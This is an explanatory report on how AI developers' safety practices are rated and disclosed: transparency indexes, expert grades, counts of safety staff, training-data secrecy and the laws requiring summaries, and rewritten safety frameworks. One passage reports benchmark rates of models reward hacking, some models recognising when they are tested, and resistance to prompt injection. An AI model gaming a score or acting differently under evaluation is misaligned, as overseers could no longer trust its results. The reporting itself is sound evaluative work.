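IBM scored 100% on both groups of data indicators, which shows that disclosure is possible. But IBM sells mainly to businesses, which want to know what they are building on, and it put the total cost of a model in its Granite 3 series at $10 million. It probably had less to lose by revealing its methods than a company that spent far more on a frontier model.

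The risk indicators are more relevant to the complaint about hasty launches. Only AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI got the point for testing a model's risks before release and publishing the results at launch. Google did not, which fits the late model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model family the researchers used to score the company. Only Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI published tests of how well their safeguards worked.

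Only ten of the 100 indicators concern the model's risks and the safeguards the developer trains into it, so a company can gain many points elsewhere. Even these ten reward a company for publishing a result, whether it is reassuring or alarming. IBM scored 95 and Anthropic 46. Outsiders can therefore learn a lot about IBM's model, but the scores don't show that it is safer than Anthropic's.

### Whether the scores change anything

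When the index began in 2023, Rishi Bommasani, one of its leaders, said he hoped that showing companies how they compared with competitors would "motivate them to improve their transparency", according to Stanford HAI's *Introducing The Foundation Model Transparency Index*.

The 2024 edition gave him some reason for optimism. Fourteen companies wrote reports, disclosing previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. Every company also scored in 2023 disclosed something new. The index almost certainly caused these disclosures, because the companies made them in reports written for it. Some were modest, though, such as several companies' clarification that they had used no human labor to create training data.

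The effect did not last for every company. The share of contacted companies that agreed to write a report fell from 74% in 2024 to 30% in 2025, according to Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025). Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia were among those that declined. One company said it was not really an AI developer, and another said its team was too busy. A third thought this kind of transparency was unsuitable for a company that sells to businesses, although the three highest scorers all sell to businesses.

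The index still prompted some disclosure in 2025. Eight of the 13 companies described how they protect their models from theft, and Wan and colleagues say that some did so because of the index. But all the changes they credit to the index concern what companies publish or how companies prepare their reports. Wan and colleagues don't claim that a score led any company to test a model for longer or delay a launch.

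Wan and colleagues also noticed that the largest American developers had similar scores. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all scored between 31 and 46, and all belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI safety. The researchers suggest this is because big companies want to avoid a very low ranking but have little incentive to earn a very high one. They had no evidence that the forum coordinates its members' answers.

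This is plausible because few ChatGPT users would switch to another chatbot over a list of data sources, whereas a business that builds a product on someone else's model takes on some of that model's risks. But the researchers are inferring motives from one year's scores. Meta finished a point below DeepSeek, which had not written a report, so Meta apparently made little effort to avoid a low ranking.

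### Scoring the White House promises

Kevin Klyman and Bommasani, who both worked on the transparency index, used a similar method with Wang and colleagues to check whether companies had kept their 2023 promises to the White House. The team divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, using the commitments' own wording, and scored all 16 signatories on evidence published by the end of 2024.

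The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%, although Apple had signed only that July and so had less than six months to show results.

Companies did worst on the commitment to protect model weights, the numbers a model learns in training. Someone who steals them can run the model without the developer's permission or safeguards. The average score on this commitment was 17%, and 11 of the 16 companies scored zero.

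A company that scored zero may still have protected its weights. Only one of the eight commitments, on public reporting, required companies to publish anything, and a company may have good reasons to keep its security arrangements private. Some signatories also develop few models of their own. But when the transparency index later covered protection against theft, even Anthropic and Google, which had withheld other information on security grounds, gave enough detail to earn the point, so companies can evidently describe such measures in general terms without helping thieves.

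OpenAI's high score needs the same caution. It covers 2024, when Jan Leike resigned over safety and OpenAI tested GPT-4o in a week. Wang and colleagues used only what companies had published about themselves and excluded leaks and press reports, so accounts from Leike or anonymous testers could not lower the score. This was fair to the companies, because each could improve its result by publishing more. But the 83% is therefore evidence that OpenAI documented its efforts well, and very little evidence of whether its testers had enough time.

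### The AI Safety Index

The nonprofit Future of Life Institute takes a broader approach and asks experts for their judgment. The fourth edition of its *AI Safety Index*, published in July 2026, grades nine companies.

The institute's staff first collect evidence on 37 indicators in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, governance, information sharing and "existential safety". Existential safety means a company's preparation for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. The evidence includes company documents, press reports, models' results on safety benchmarks, and answers to a 35-question survey.

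Seven outside experts then grade the companies from A to F, each in the areas they know best. They include Stuart Russell of Berkeley, David Krueger of the University of Montreal, and Robert Trager, the Oxford researcher who has questioned OpenAI's case for iterative deployment. The experts decide how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averages their grades within each area, then averages the six area grades to get an overall grade.

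| Company | Overall, December 2025 | Overall, July 2026 | Risk assessment, July 2026 | Existential safety, July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | C+ | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | C+ | D |
| Meta | D | D+ | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D | D- | F | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | F | F |
| xAI | D | F | D- | F |
| DeepSeek | D | F | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | F | F | F |

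The recommendations are often more informative than the grades. The institute wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group, the internal body that had little time to review GPT-4o. It considers Meta's written whistleblowing policy reasonable but says the company undermines it by enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, the kind of contract OpenAI gave up in 2024. The experts also criticized the four highest-ranked companies for weakening earlier pledges to pause development near certain danger levels.

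Because the institute accepts press reports and benchmark results, a company cannot earn a good grade just by publishing the right documents. But the institute depends heavily on what companies choose to reveal. It cannot verify their claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. It also cannot judge how much they spend on protecting model weights, because they rarely disclose it.

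Small changes in the grades don't mean much. Trager was new to the panel in 2026, and the institute had added indicators on major safety incidents and military use. Either change could help explain OpenAI's drop from C+ to C. The institute keeps each expert's grades confidential, so a C could reflect broad agreement or a split between a B and a D.

The panel's views are another possible source of bias. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) noted that the institute has long called for aggressive action against catastrophic risks and that several of the experts share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed an October 2025 statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe, and another is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. A careful company could reasonably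 refuse both, but these are only two of the ten indicators on information sharing, so they probably affect the overall grades very little.

The panel's outlook matters more for existential safety, where no company got above a D+. Fortune (2025) reported that every company also received a D or an F in the previous edition. An expert who thinks nobody yet knows how to control a superintelligent system has good reason to fail every company. Such a grade may be justified, but it reflects the state of the science as well as the company's conduct.

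Mistral told Axios that the index penalizes developers of open models. When a company publishes a model's weights, its customers can adjust the model and add the safety controls they need, and outsiders can examine it. Mistral also argued that letting a few companies decide in private what is safe for everyone else is itself a risk.

The objection has some merit, because one indicator covers whether a company prevents customers from removing safeguards through further training, and a developer has much less control over this once it has published the weights. But open weights don't prevent a company from publishing a safety framework or explaining who can stop a launch, and Mistral got an F in both areas too. Mistral also doesn't publish the weights of all its models. Medium 3, its model in the 2025 transparency index, has closed weights, and the company scored zero on all 34 indicators about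 how it was built.

Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios the survey was "already having an impact in internal discussions" at the companies. As evidence, he said more than half had answered it, while hardly any had been interested at first. But he did not name a decision the survey had changed, and participation has not grown recently. Five of eight companies answered for the December 2025 edition and five of nine for the next. xAI, which had answered before, dropped out.

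### Counting safety staff

In March 2026 a Bloomberg columnist tried to measure what companies invest in safety instead of what they publish about it. After the main laboratories declined to tell her how many people worked on safety, she asked Glass.ai, a London business-intelligence firm, for an estimate. Her column, carried by Mint, reports that Glass.ai identified 373 people working full time on safety at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic and xAI. They made up about 3% of the four companies' combined staff of more than 11,000.

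Glass.ai searched LinkedIn profiles, company websites, news articles and other public sources for people doing safety-related work, such as aligning models with human values or protecting users' mental health. It used a broad definition that included temporary research fellows, participants in programs that pay for reports of security flaws, and staff with vague titles such as "member of technical staff". Some of these people may not be employees, which would make the estimate too high, but the search would also have missed people who don't describe their work online.

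OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic all said the estimate was too low, but none gave its own figure. Anthropic said the estimate of 119 people "materially understates" how many of its staff work daily to reduce risks from advanced AI, because safety is part of the work of all its main teams. xAI did not respond.

Anthropic's explanation is reasonable, since an engineer who spends half the week on safeguards is hard to classify. But even if the true number of safety staff were three times the estimate, they would make up only about a tenth of the workforce.

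Even an exact count of safety staff would leave out much of what Leike complained about. His team had people but could not get enough computing power, and a headcount doesn't show whether safety staff can delay a launch. There is also no agreement on what share of employees should work on safety. The count would be more useful if companies published it every year using a fixed definition, so that outsiders could see whether safety teams were growing as fast as the rest of the business.

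### Testing the models themselves

Some evaluators avoid the problem of self-reporting by testing how models behave. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* describes a public tracker from the safety start-up Gray Swan that covers 17 benchmarks. One benchmark measures reward hacking, in which a model exploits a loophole to get a high score without doing the task. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra did this in 0.8% of cases, xAI's Grok 4.7 in 50.9% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%.

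Another benchmark measures resistance to prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material the model reads. A different Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, did best, with attackers succeeding 2.3% of the time. A single grade for Google would hide the difference between these two models.

Open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate, which weakens Mistral's defense. Customers can add their own controls, as Mistral says, but Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's co-founder and chief scientist, argues that a business that self-hosts such a model wants reasonable behavior built in from the start.

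These results come closer to measuring safety than a count of published documents does, although some models recognize when they are being tested, as Muse Spark often did. The results don't show how long the developer tested the model or whether anyone objected to the launch. Gray Swan is also not fully independent of the companies it ranks. It says it funds its public evaluations independently and controls the findings, but Kolter has also chaired OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, and an OpenAI model came first on reward hacking.

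## Secrecy about training data

Some developers that scored zero for training data disclosure in the 2025 transparency index used to publish this information voluntarily. When OpenAI released GPT-2 in 2019, it said the training text came from about eight million web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and it posted a list of the 1,000 websites that had supplied the most. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 listed five datasets, with the size of each and its share of the training. The largest was a filtered copy of Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. OpenAI identified two others only as "Books1" and "Books2" and did not explain where those books came from.

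### How developers stopped listing their data

In its March 2023 technical report on GPT-4, OpenAI disclosed only that it had trained the model on publicly available data, such as internet data, and data licensed from other companies. It withheld all other details of the dataset, as well as the model's size, hardware and training method, citing "the competitive landscape and the safety implications of large-scale models".

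Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, told The Verge that week that competition was currently a stronger reason for secrecy than safety, though he expected safety to become as strong a reason. He also said that OpenAI had been wrong to share so much in the past. He did not reply when the reporter asked whether the company could rule out pirated material in its training data.

Meta also began to disclose less about its training data in 2023. In February it listed the seven data sources for its first Llama model and the percentage that each contributed. In July it said only that Llama 2 was trained on a new mix of publicly available data.

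The best-known example of this secrecy is a March 2024 interview about Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Joanna Stern of the Wall Street Journal asked Mira Murati, then chief technology officer, what data the company had used to train it. Murati said the data was publicly available or licensed. When Stern asked about YouTube, Murati said she wasn't sure. She was not confident about Facebook and Instagram either, and then declined to give details. After the interview, she confirmed that the licensed data included content from Shutterstock, a stock-image company.

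An executive may not know every source behind a model and shouldn't guess in a recorded interview, but Murati could also have checked afterward whether YouTube videos were used. The following month, the New York Times reported that OpenAI had transcribed more than a million hours of YouTube videos to get text for GPT-4. GPT-4 was not the model Murati had been asked about, but the report explains why the question was awkward.

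### Why the data matters to safety

Most disputes over training data concern copyright, but safety researchers also have reasons to ask what a model learned from. Evaluators often test models on fixed sets of questions. If those questions and their answers are in the training data, the model can repeat answers it has memorized, and its score will overstate its ability. Memorized answers can also make a model look safer than it is in a test of safe behavior.

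Parts of BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, accidentally got into GPT-4's training data, so OpenAI left BIG-bench out of its results. Outsiders would have had great difficulty discovering this. Wan and colleagues found that none of the companies in their 2025 index adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests.

Models can also memorize personal information. In late 2023, researchers asked ChatGPT to repeat one word forever, and it eventually produced passages from its training data, including a real person's contact details. People can't easily find out in advance whether a developer has used their data. Researchers at two California universities sent formal requests for their personal data to companies including OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft, and none of the replies addressed the question about training data, according to the NYU Engelberg Center's *Tech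 Policy Experts at NYU, UCLA, and USC Call On CPPA*.

In December 2023 the Stanford Internet Observatory reported that LAION-5B, a public dataset used to train the image generator Stable Diffusion, contained links to more than 1,000 confirmed images of child sexual abuse. The dataset's makers withdrew it and later released a cleaned version. *What Data Was Your AI Trained On?* (Whitmer and Rashkovich, 2026) points out that the public knows about this only because outsiders could inspect the dataset. If a company's private dataset contained the same material, only its own staff could find it.

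Some lawful material is dangerous too. A model trained on detailed virology papers may be more useful to someone trying to make a biological weapon. A developer can reduce this risk by removing such papers before training. An evaluator who knew whether a company had done so, and how thoroughly, could judge much better how far the model's safety depends on its refusing to answer.

### The reasons for secrecy

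Developers most often defend secrecy as a way to protect trade secrets. xAI has argued in court that training datasets are "valuable precisely because they are not public", according to Bloomberg Law's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). That is probably true of some details. A competitor that knew exactly how a company filtered its data and in what proportions it mixed its sources could skip months of expensive experiments. But it would gain very little from learning that the company used Common Crawl, which anyone can download. The argument therefore supports withholding filtering methods and proportions much better than it supports keeping every source secret.

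Google's worry that attackers could plant harmful material in its data is a more limited reason for secrecy. An attacker would like to know which obscure websites a company collects, but can already guess that most developers use Wikipedia and Common Crawl. The worry also does not explain why a company would refuse to say whether it had licensed its books.

The risk of being sued explains much of what companies withhold, though they are less willing to mention it. Authors who sued OpenAI in June 2023 used the published sizes of Books1 and Books2 to argue that the books must have come from pirate websites. Authors who sued Meta the next month cited its Llama paper, which named a dataset containing pirated books. Other developers' lawyers could see that publishing a list of sources had helped the plaintiffs.

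The timing suggests that lawsuits were not the only cause of the secrecy. OpenAI withheld the GPT-4 data three months before the first of these authors sued, although programmers and artists had already sued AI companies. Companies may have first kept their data secret because of competition, and the lawsuits then gave them a reason to continue.

### What Bartz v. Anthropic revealed

Disclosing training data can make it easier to sue a developer. In August 2024 the writer Andrea Bartz and two other authors sued Anthropic for copyright infringement. Their complaint relied partly on Anthropic's acknowledgment that it had used the Pile, a public collection of text that included nearly 200,000 pirated books.

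Once the case was under way, Anthropic had to hand over internal records, and the authors learned much more. In a June 2025 order, Judge William Alsup wrote that the company had downloaded at least five million books from one pirate library, LibGen, and at least two million from another. It had later spent millions of dollars on print books, cut off the bindings, scanned the pages and thrown the paper away. Anthropic had not voluntarily made any of this public.

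Alsup ruled that training a model on books and scanning books that Anthropic had bought were both fair use, which US copyright law permits without the owner's consent. But he refused to excuse the pirated copies, which the company had kept in a permanent library whether or not it used them for training. In July he allowed the authors to represent other copyright owners whose books came from the two pirate libraries. He excluded the collection in the Pile, the one Anthropic had acknowledged.

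US law allows damages of up to $150,000 for each willfully infringed work, or more than $70 billion for about 480,000 books. Anthropic agreed in September 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 a book, and to destroy the pirated files. Authors could then search an online list of the books covered by the settlement to learn whether Anthropic had downloaded a particular title, though not whether it had trained a model on it.

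The case could give other developers reasons both to disclose their training data and to keep it secret. Anthropic got into trouble for using pirate libraries, and the ruling suggests that a company that buys its books can safely say so. But the ruling came from one trial judge. Two days later, in the Meta case, Judge Vince Chhabria wrote that training on copyrighted books without permission would often be illegal. He still ruled for Meta, because the plaintiffs had argued their case badly. A cautious lawyer would still advise a company to name as few sources as possible, especially now that the Anthropic case has cost $1.5 billion.

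Lawsuits are also an unreliable way to inform the public. Courts often let only the opposing lawyers see a company's data, and a settlement ends the case before more can come out at trial. Plaintiffs look for copied books, so they have little reason to search for leaked test questions or virology papers.

### The European template

The European Union's AI Act has required developers to publish a summary of the content used to train each new general-purpose model since 2 August 2025. They must use the template in the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025), which covers every stage of training and applies to open models too. OpenAI filled it in for its flagship model in *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), dated the day before the model went on sale in the EU.

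| Subject | What a developer must give | What OpenAI gave for GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Size | One of three broad ranges for each type of content | The top range for all four: more than 10 trillion tokens of text, 1 billion images, and 1 million hours each of audio and video |
| General character | Types of content, languages and latest collection date | Broad descriptions; many languages, with strong English coverage; some data from as late as August 2026 |
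| Public datasets | Names and links for large ones, a description of the rest | Common Crawl, for text; no names for images, audio or video |
| Licensed data | Whether there is any, and of what type | "Other", with a reference to broad partnerships |
| Other private data | Names only if already public, otherwise a description | Data from unnamed partners in many fields |
| Data collected from websites | The crawler's name and behavior, dates, types of site, and the top 10% of domain names | GPTBot, from about March 2013 to May 2026; types of site but no domain names |
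| User data | Whether it was used, and from which products | Yes, from products such as ChatGPT and Codex, subject to users' settings |
| AI-generated data | The models that produced it | GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 and unnamed others |
| Other sources | A description | Data from OpenAI, its vendors and experienced professionals |
| Processing | How the developer respects opt-outs and removes illegal content | It follows websites' instructions to GPTBot and uses several kinds of filter |

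This disclosure gives more detail than Murati gave Stern or OpenAI published about GPT-4. ChatGPT conversations may have been used to train the model, and OpenAI uses a US government list of notorious piracy sites when deciding which websites to exclude. The lawsuit against Anthropic over pirated books shows why such a filter matters.

The largest omission is the domain names. The template requires a list of the names that make up the top 10%, ranked by how much content the developer took from each, and suggests providing it as a downloadable file. OpenAI instead listed categories such as technical repositories, government resources and "community and general-interest sites". OpenAI could cite the Commission's accompanying notice, which describes this part as a "summarised narrative form", but that reading seems weak because a footnote in the same notice requires the actual names. In 2019,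 OpenAI voluntarily published a list of this kind.

Without the names, a reader still can't tell whether YouTube was a major source. OpenAI doesn't mention news or books anywhere in the summary, although the template gives news sites and fiction as examples of what to report. The Commission also recommends, but does not require, that companies tell rightsholders on request whether they collected content from a particular website. OpenAI doesn't mention offering this in the summary.

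Two of OpenAI's other answers are puzzling. A public dataset counts as large if it makes up more than 3% of all the public datasets used for that type of content. OpenAI said it used public image datasets but named none. For none to be large, there would have to be at least 34. That is possible, but a single dataset can contain billions of images. OpenAI also gave a starting date for web collection more than two years before it was founded. It may have acquired someone else's older collection or given the date of the pages rather than the date it collected them, but it did not explain.

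The template would leave some safety questions open even if a company completed every field properly. It doesn't require developers to disclose the exact mix of sources or how much the training data overlaps with tests. The section on illegal content covers child sexual abuse material and terrorist content, but developers don't have to say whether they removed lawful papers that could help someone make a weapon.

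### California's AB 2013

California's law on training data, AB 2013, took effect on 1 January 2026. It applies to generative AI systems available to Californians and released since the start of 2022, whatever the size of the developer, with exceptions for some security, aviation and defense systems. California Civil Code's *Civil Code section 3111* requires a "high-level summary" of the datasets. Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, set out the 12 topics it must cover:

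- the sources or owners of the datasets, and how the data serves the system's purpose;
- how many data points the datasets contain, which the developer may give as a range, and of what types;
- whether they include material protected by copyright, trademark or patent, and whether the developer bought or licensed them;
- whether they include personal information, or aggregate information about consumers;
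- how and why the developer cleaned or processed the data;
- when it collected the data, when it first used it, and whether it used synthetic data.

California's statute does not provide a standard form, as the EU does with its template, or define how much detail makes a summary adequate. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* covers every system the company offers in the state, from ChatGPT to its image and video tools, in roughly 250 words and names no dataset.

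OpenAI says its training data amounts to "trillions of tokens", may include copyrighted work and personal information, and comes from public sources, partners, users and paid trainers. It says it also uses synthetic data. OpenAI does not clearly say whether it bought or licensed any data, only that it works with third parties to access data. It also does not explain what its processing removes.

OpenAI wrote that it began collecting data around 2018 and first used its datasets in 2021, although it had released GPT-2 and GPT-3 before then. It may have meant only the systems covered by the law. Even so, the starting dates on this page and in the European summary are five years apart.

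Other companies have been just as general. PYMNTS's *AI Developers Avoid Details in Initial Training Data Disclosures Under California Statute* (2026) found that OpenAI and Anthropic both kept to broad descriptions. Inflection AI's *Training Data Transparency Statement* (2025) is easier to check because it covers the topics under numbered headings, but it describes the sources just as broadly, as "publicly accessible, licensed, and proprietary datasets". The law firm Goodwin (2026) observed that many developers seemed to be waiting for the biggest companies to publish first and would probably copy their approach. OpenAI's short page may therefore have become a template for the rest of the industry.

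Writers and artists wanted to know whether their own work had been used. *OpenAI Urges Lawmakers to Drop Copyright Focus* (Wu, 2025) reports that in December 2025 California lawmakers discussed making developers tell copyright holders whether a particular work was in the training data, and that an OpenAI representative urged them not to. He argued that AI companies were increasingly working with rightsholders through licensing deals. Such deals do little to help an author without one find out whether she has a claim.

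### xAI's challenge

xAI sued California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, on 29 December 2025, three days before the law took effect. It nevertheless published a summary, which Popular AI describes as similarly broad.

xAI makes three constitutional arguments against AB 2013. It says the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak about how it builds its chatbot, Grok. It also says the law is too vague to follow. Finally, it argues that its datasets are trade secrets and that making it publish them takes its property without compensation, which the Fifth Amendment forbids. Mondaq's *When Courts Become The Regulator* points out that the law also covers systems released before it existed, so their developers could not have known they would have to disclose anything about them.

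The outcome depends largely on how strictly a court examines the law. xAI wants strict scrutiny, under which California would have to prove that the rule serves a compelling interest and is narrowly designed to do so. The state says the summaries are factual information about a product, like much other commercial disclosure, and need only pass an easier test. It argues that the summaries help people compare systems and judge where biases or weaknesses might come from. It also says xAI has not identified any trade secret it would have to reveal.

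On 4 March 2026, Judge Jesus Bernal refused to block the law while the case continued. He treated the summaries as probably commercial speech and applied intermediate scrutiny, which is less demanding than strict scrutiny. He accepted that a dataset could be a trade secret, but said xAI had not shown what was special about its own data. He criticized its "generalizations and hypotheticals" about the industry, as quoted in Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026). The decision was preliminary, so Bernal did not rule that the law is constitutional.

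xAI appealed to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, and called the decision "flawed from top to bottom", according to Moreno (2026), in *X.AI Urges 9th Circ. To Block Calif. AI Data Disclosure Law*. It argued in September that even a partial list of sources could show rivals what to collect. Several groups supported the state, including AI researchers who warned that undisclosed data can conceal personal information, illegal material and leaked test questions, as reported in MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026).

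Three judges heard the appeal on 18 November. *9th Circ. Doubts XAI's Challenge To Calif.'s AI Disclosure Law* (Atkins, 2026) reports that they seemed skeptical of xAI and cited recent decisions upholding disclosure laws on drug prices and climate change. But Popular AI reports that one judge, Danielle Forrest, asked the state's lawyer where the state's power to demand information would end. The court had not published a decision by 28 November, and the law remained in force.

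The 9 November climate decision partly supports each side. The court let California require companies to report emissions from their own operations and from the energy they buy. It blocked the rules on emissions elsewhere in the supply chain and on climate-related financial risk, according to Mayer Brown's *U.S. Court Of Appeals For The Ninth Circuit Issues Ruling* (2026). Facts about what a company put into its own product seem closer to the disclosures the court allowed, which favors California.

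California defends the law as undemanding, which answers the trade-secret argument, but it must also show that the summaries serve an important purpose. If a page like OpenAI's is enough to comply, consumers gain very little from it. Otherwise, the state needs to explain what more the law requires, and xAI's complaint about vagueness becomes stronger.

Legal experts told Transformer for *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that a broad ruling for xAI could also threaten other AI disclosure laws. An obvious candidate is SB 53, which requires developers to publish safety information.

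### Enforcement so far

The EU's AI Office could not enforce the rules on general-purpose models until 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect. Version 1 of OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.5* (2026) is dated 29 July, and version 1 of its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-5.2* (2026) is dated 30 July. OpenAI had released GPT-5.2 the previous December, and the summary was due by the time the model went on sale in the EU. Unless an earlier version existed, the summary was about seven months late and appeared three days before OpenAI could be fined. The threat of a fine probably influenced OpenAI more than the legal duty alone had.

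The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, whose firm represents AI developers in Europe. Some requests concerned safety and security. Others went to companies that had neither published a training summary nor taken part in informal talks with the office. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* counts more than 30 companies in this second group alone, while Boursorama's *IA : après une série d'incidents, l'UE réclame des informations* (2026) gives that figure for all the requests. The Commission did not name the recipients.

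Such a request is an early step that can lead to a formal investigation. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher, but accounts of the requests mention no fines. The office has so far concentrated on companies that published nothing. It will face a harder decision on whether to accept summaries like OpenAI's, which leave out the domain names. It can check whether a company has completed the template correctly, but it will not investigate whether the company used a particular book or song. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026) reports that by October the Commission was facing criticism over the pace and resources of its enforcement.

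California has taken less visible action. AB 2013 has no penalties of its own, so the attorney general would probably have to sue under the state's general law against unfair business practices. Bonta's department has asked for money to monitor and enforce the disclosure rule. But *XAI Presses Judge To Block California's AI Disclosure Law* (Weld, 2026) reported that in March xAI was still complaining that the state had not properly told the court whether it planned any enforcement. At the end of November, Popular AI described how California might act against an inadequate summary but reported no case in which the state had done so.

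## Safety frameworks rewritten under competition

A company writes its own safety framework and can rewrite it, so outsiders who check a system card against the current framework may be holding the company to weaker promises than it made a year earlier. OpenAI in April 2025 and Anthropic in February 2026 each loosened its framework to allow for competitors that take fewer precautions. Both announced the changes that drew the most criticism, but *Silent Revision* (Zhu, 2026), an Oxford Internet Institute study, found that these companies and others had also changed many commitments without identifying those changes in their announcements.

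### OpenAI's revision of April 2025

In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the company rated each model's risk as low, medium, high or critical in four categories. One of them, model autonomy, covered a model's ability to act, acquire resources and do AI research by itself. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version, differs in several ways:

| Subject | December 2023 | April 2025 |
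|---|---|---|
| Categories with danger thresholds | Cybersecurity; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; persuasion; model autonomy | Cybersecurity; biological and chemical threats; AI self-improvement |
| Condition for release | Risk of "medium" or below once safeguards are in place | For a model with High capability, safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm |
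| Timing of tests | Before, during and after training, including whenever effective computing power more than doubles | Before every release the framework covers, and during development if OpenAI's forecasts justify it |
| Outside checks | Independent audits of test results; continued access for researchers and governments | Outside evaluation if OpenAI thinks a release needs it and it is available and feasible |
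| Emergency drills | Yearly, as a recommended minimum | Lower priority |
| Response to a careless competitor | None | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, under certain conditions |

Effective computing power counts better algorithms as well as more hardware.

Some of the changes made the framework stricter or more sensible. Under the old text, a model reached the Critical level for cyberattacks if it could find and exploit serious flaws in all software projects without human help. The new text requires this only for many well-protected critical systems, a threshold a model would reach sooner. OpenAI used to judge its safeguards by repeating its capability tests on the model with those safeguards in place. It now calls that approach flawed and requires a separate report on how well the safeguards work.

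The clause about competitors drew more attention. If another developer releases a system with High or Critical capability and lacks comparable safeguards, OpenAI may change the level of safeguards it requires of itself in that area. It set four conditions:

- OpenAI must rigorously confirm that this has happened.
- It must judge that the adjustment does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
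- It must publicly acknowledge the adjustment.
- It must keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's and share information to support that claim.

OpenAI argues that once a careless company has made a dangerous capability available, OpenAI's own safeguards can do less to reduce the risk. That is true, but OpenAI itself decides whether the conditions for using the clause are met, and it could easily have stronger safeguards than a competitor with almost none. Several companies could also each decide that their own adjustment added little risk, while the total risk kept rising. The most useful condition is the promise to acknowledge an adjustment publicly, because outsiders would at least know that OpenAI had used the clause. Fortune (2025) reported criticism of the clause and quoted Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute as a critic of the new framework.

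Critics also objected to OpenAI's treatment of persuasion. According to Fortune, they complained that mandatory testing for the spread of disinformation had become voluntary. OpenAI now tracks a capability only if its risk is plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI said persuasion did not meet these criteria and that it would handle the risk through its rules for model behavior, limits on political campaigning with its tools, and investigations of misuse.

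In January 2025, OpenAI rated its o3-mini model "medium", the highest rating that allowed release, for persuasion, autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. It later stopped tracking persuasion but kept tracking biological and chemical weapons, so a wish to avoid the limit may not explain the change. Persuasion arguably meets the last criterion, because an election swung by disinformation would be hard to reverse, but its harm is much harder to express in deaths or dollars.

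OpenAI moved nuclear and radiological threats, along with most of what it had called autonomy, into new "research categories". It promised to keep studying these risks but set no thresholds for them. For nuclear weapons, it argued that it could not study the risk fully by itself because the necessary expertise is classified and materials are hard to get.

Some of these subjects returned in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* of May 2026, which covers harmful manipulation as well as nuclear and radiological threats. OpenAI wrote it to meet its obligations under Californian and European law, so lawmakers probably influenced this change more than the critics of 2025 did.

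OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) presents the revision as a sharper focus on the risks that matter most. It also says that OpenAI can now improve its models more often, so it needs automated tests that can keep up, along with deeper expert checks to confirm that the tests measure the right things. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, the revision came shortly after reports that OpenAI had cut its safety testing time. OpenAI seems partly to have made official what it was already doing.

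### Anthropic's pledge to pause

Anthropic's original policy of September 2023 made a stronger promise than any in OpenAI's. Anthropic divided models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own required safeguards, and committed to pause training or delay release whenever its ability to build models exceeded its ability to protect them.

Anthropic had begun to qualify this promise before 2026. In the second version of the policy, from October 2024, it wrote that if it could not immediately provide the safeguards for the third level, ASL-3, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk". Its chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy could approve faster or simpler measures that gave the same level of assurance. Zhu found that Anthropic's account of the revision did not identify this change.

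*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research organization GovAI, explains that a footnote in the second version also let Anthropic lower its safeguards if another developer was about to pass a danger threshold without equivalent safeguards. The first version had allowed this only in an extreme emergency. Still, until February 2026 Anthropic promised to pause training if a new model matched the capabilities of one that needed ASL-3 security and that security was not ready.

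Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the general pledge. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it expects to carry out whatever its competitors do, from more ambitious recommendations for the whole industry. It wrote of the recommendations that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". Anthropic still makes a narrower promise to delay. If it has a highly capable model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close, it will wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead.

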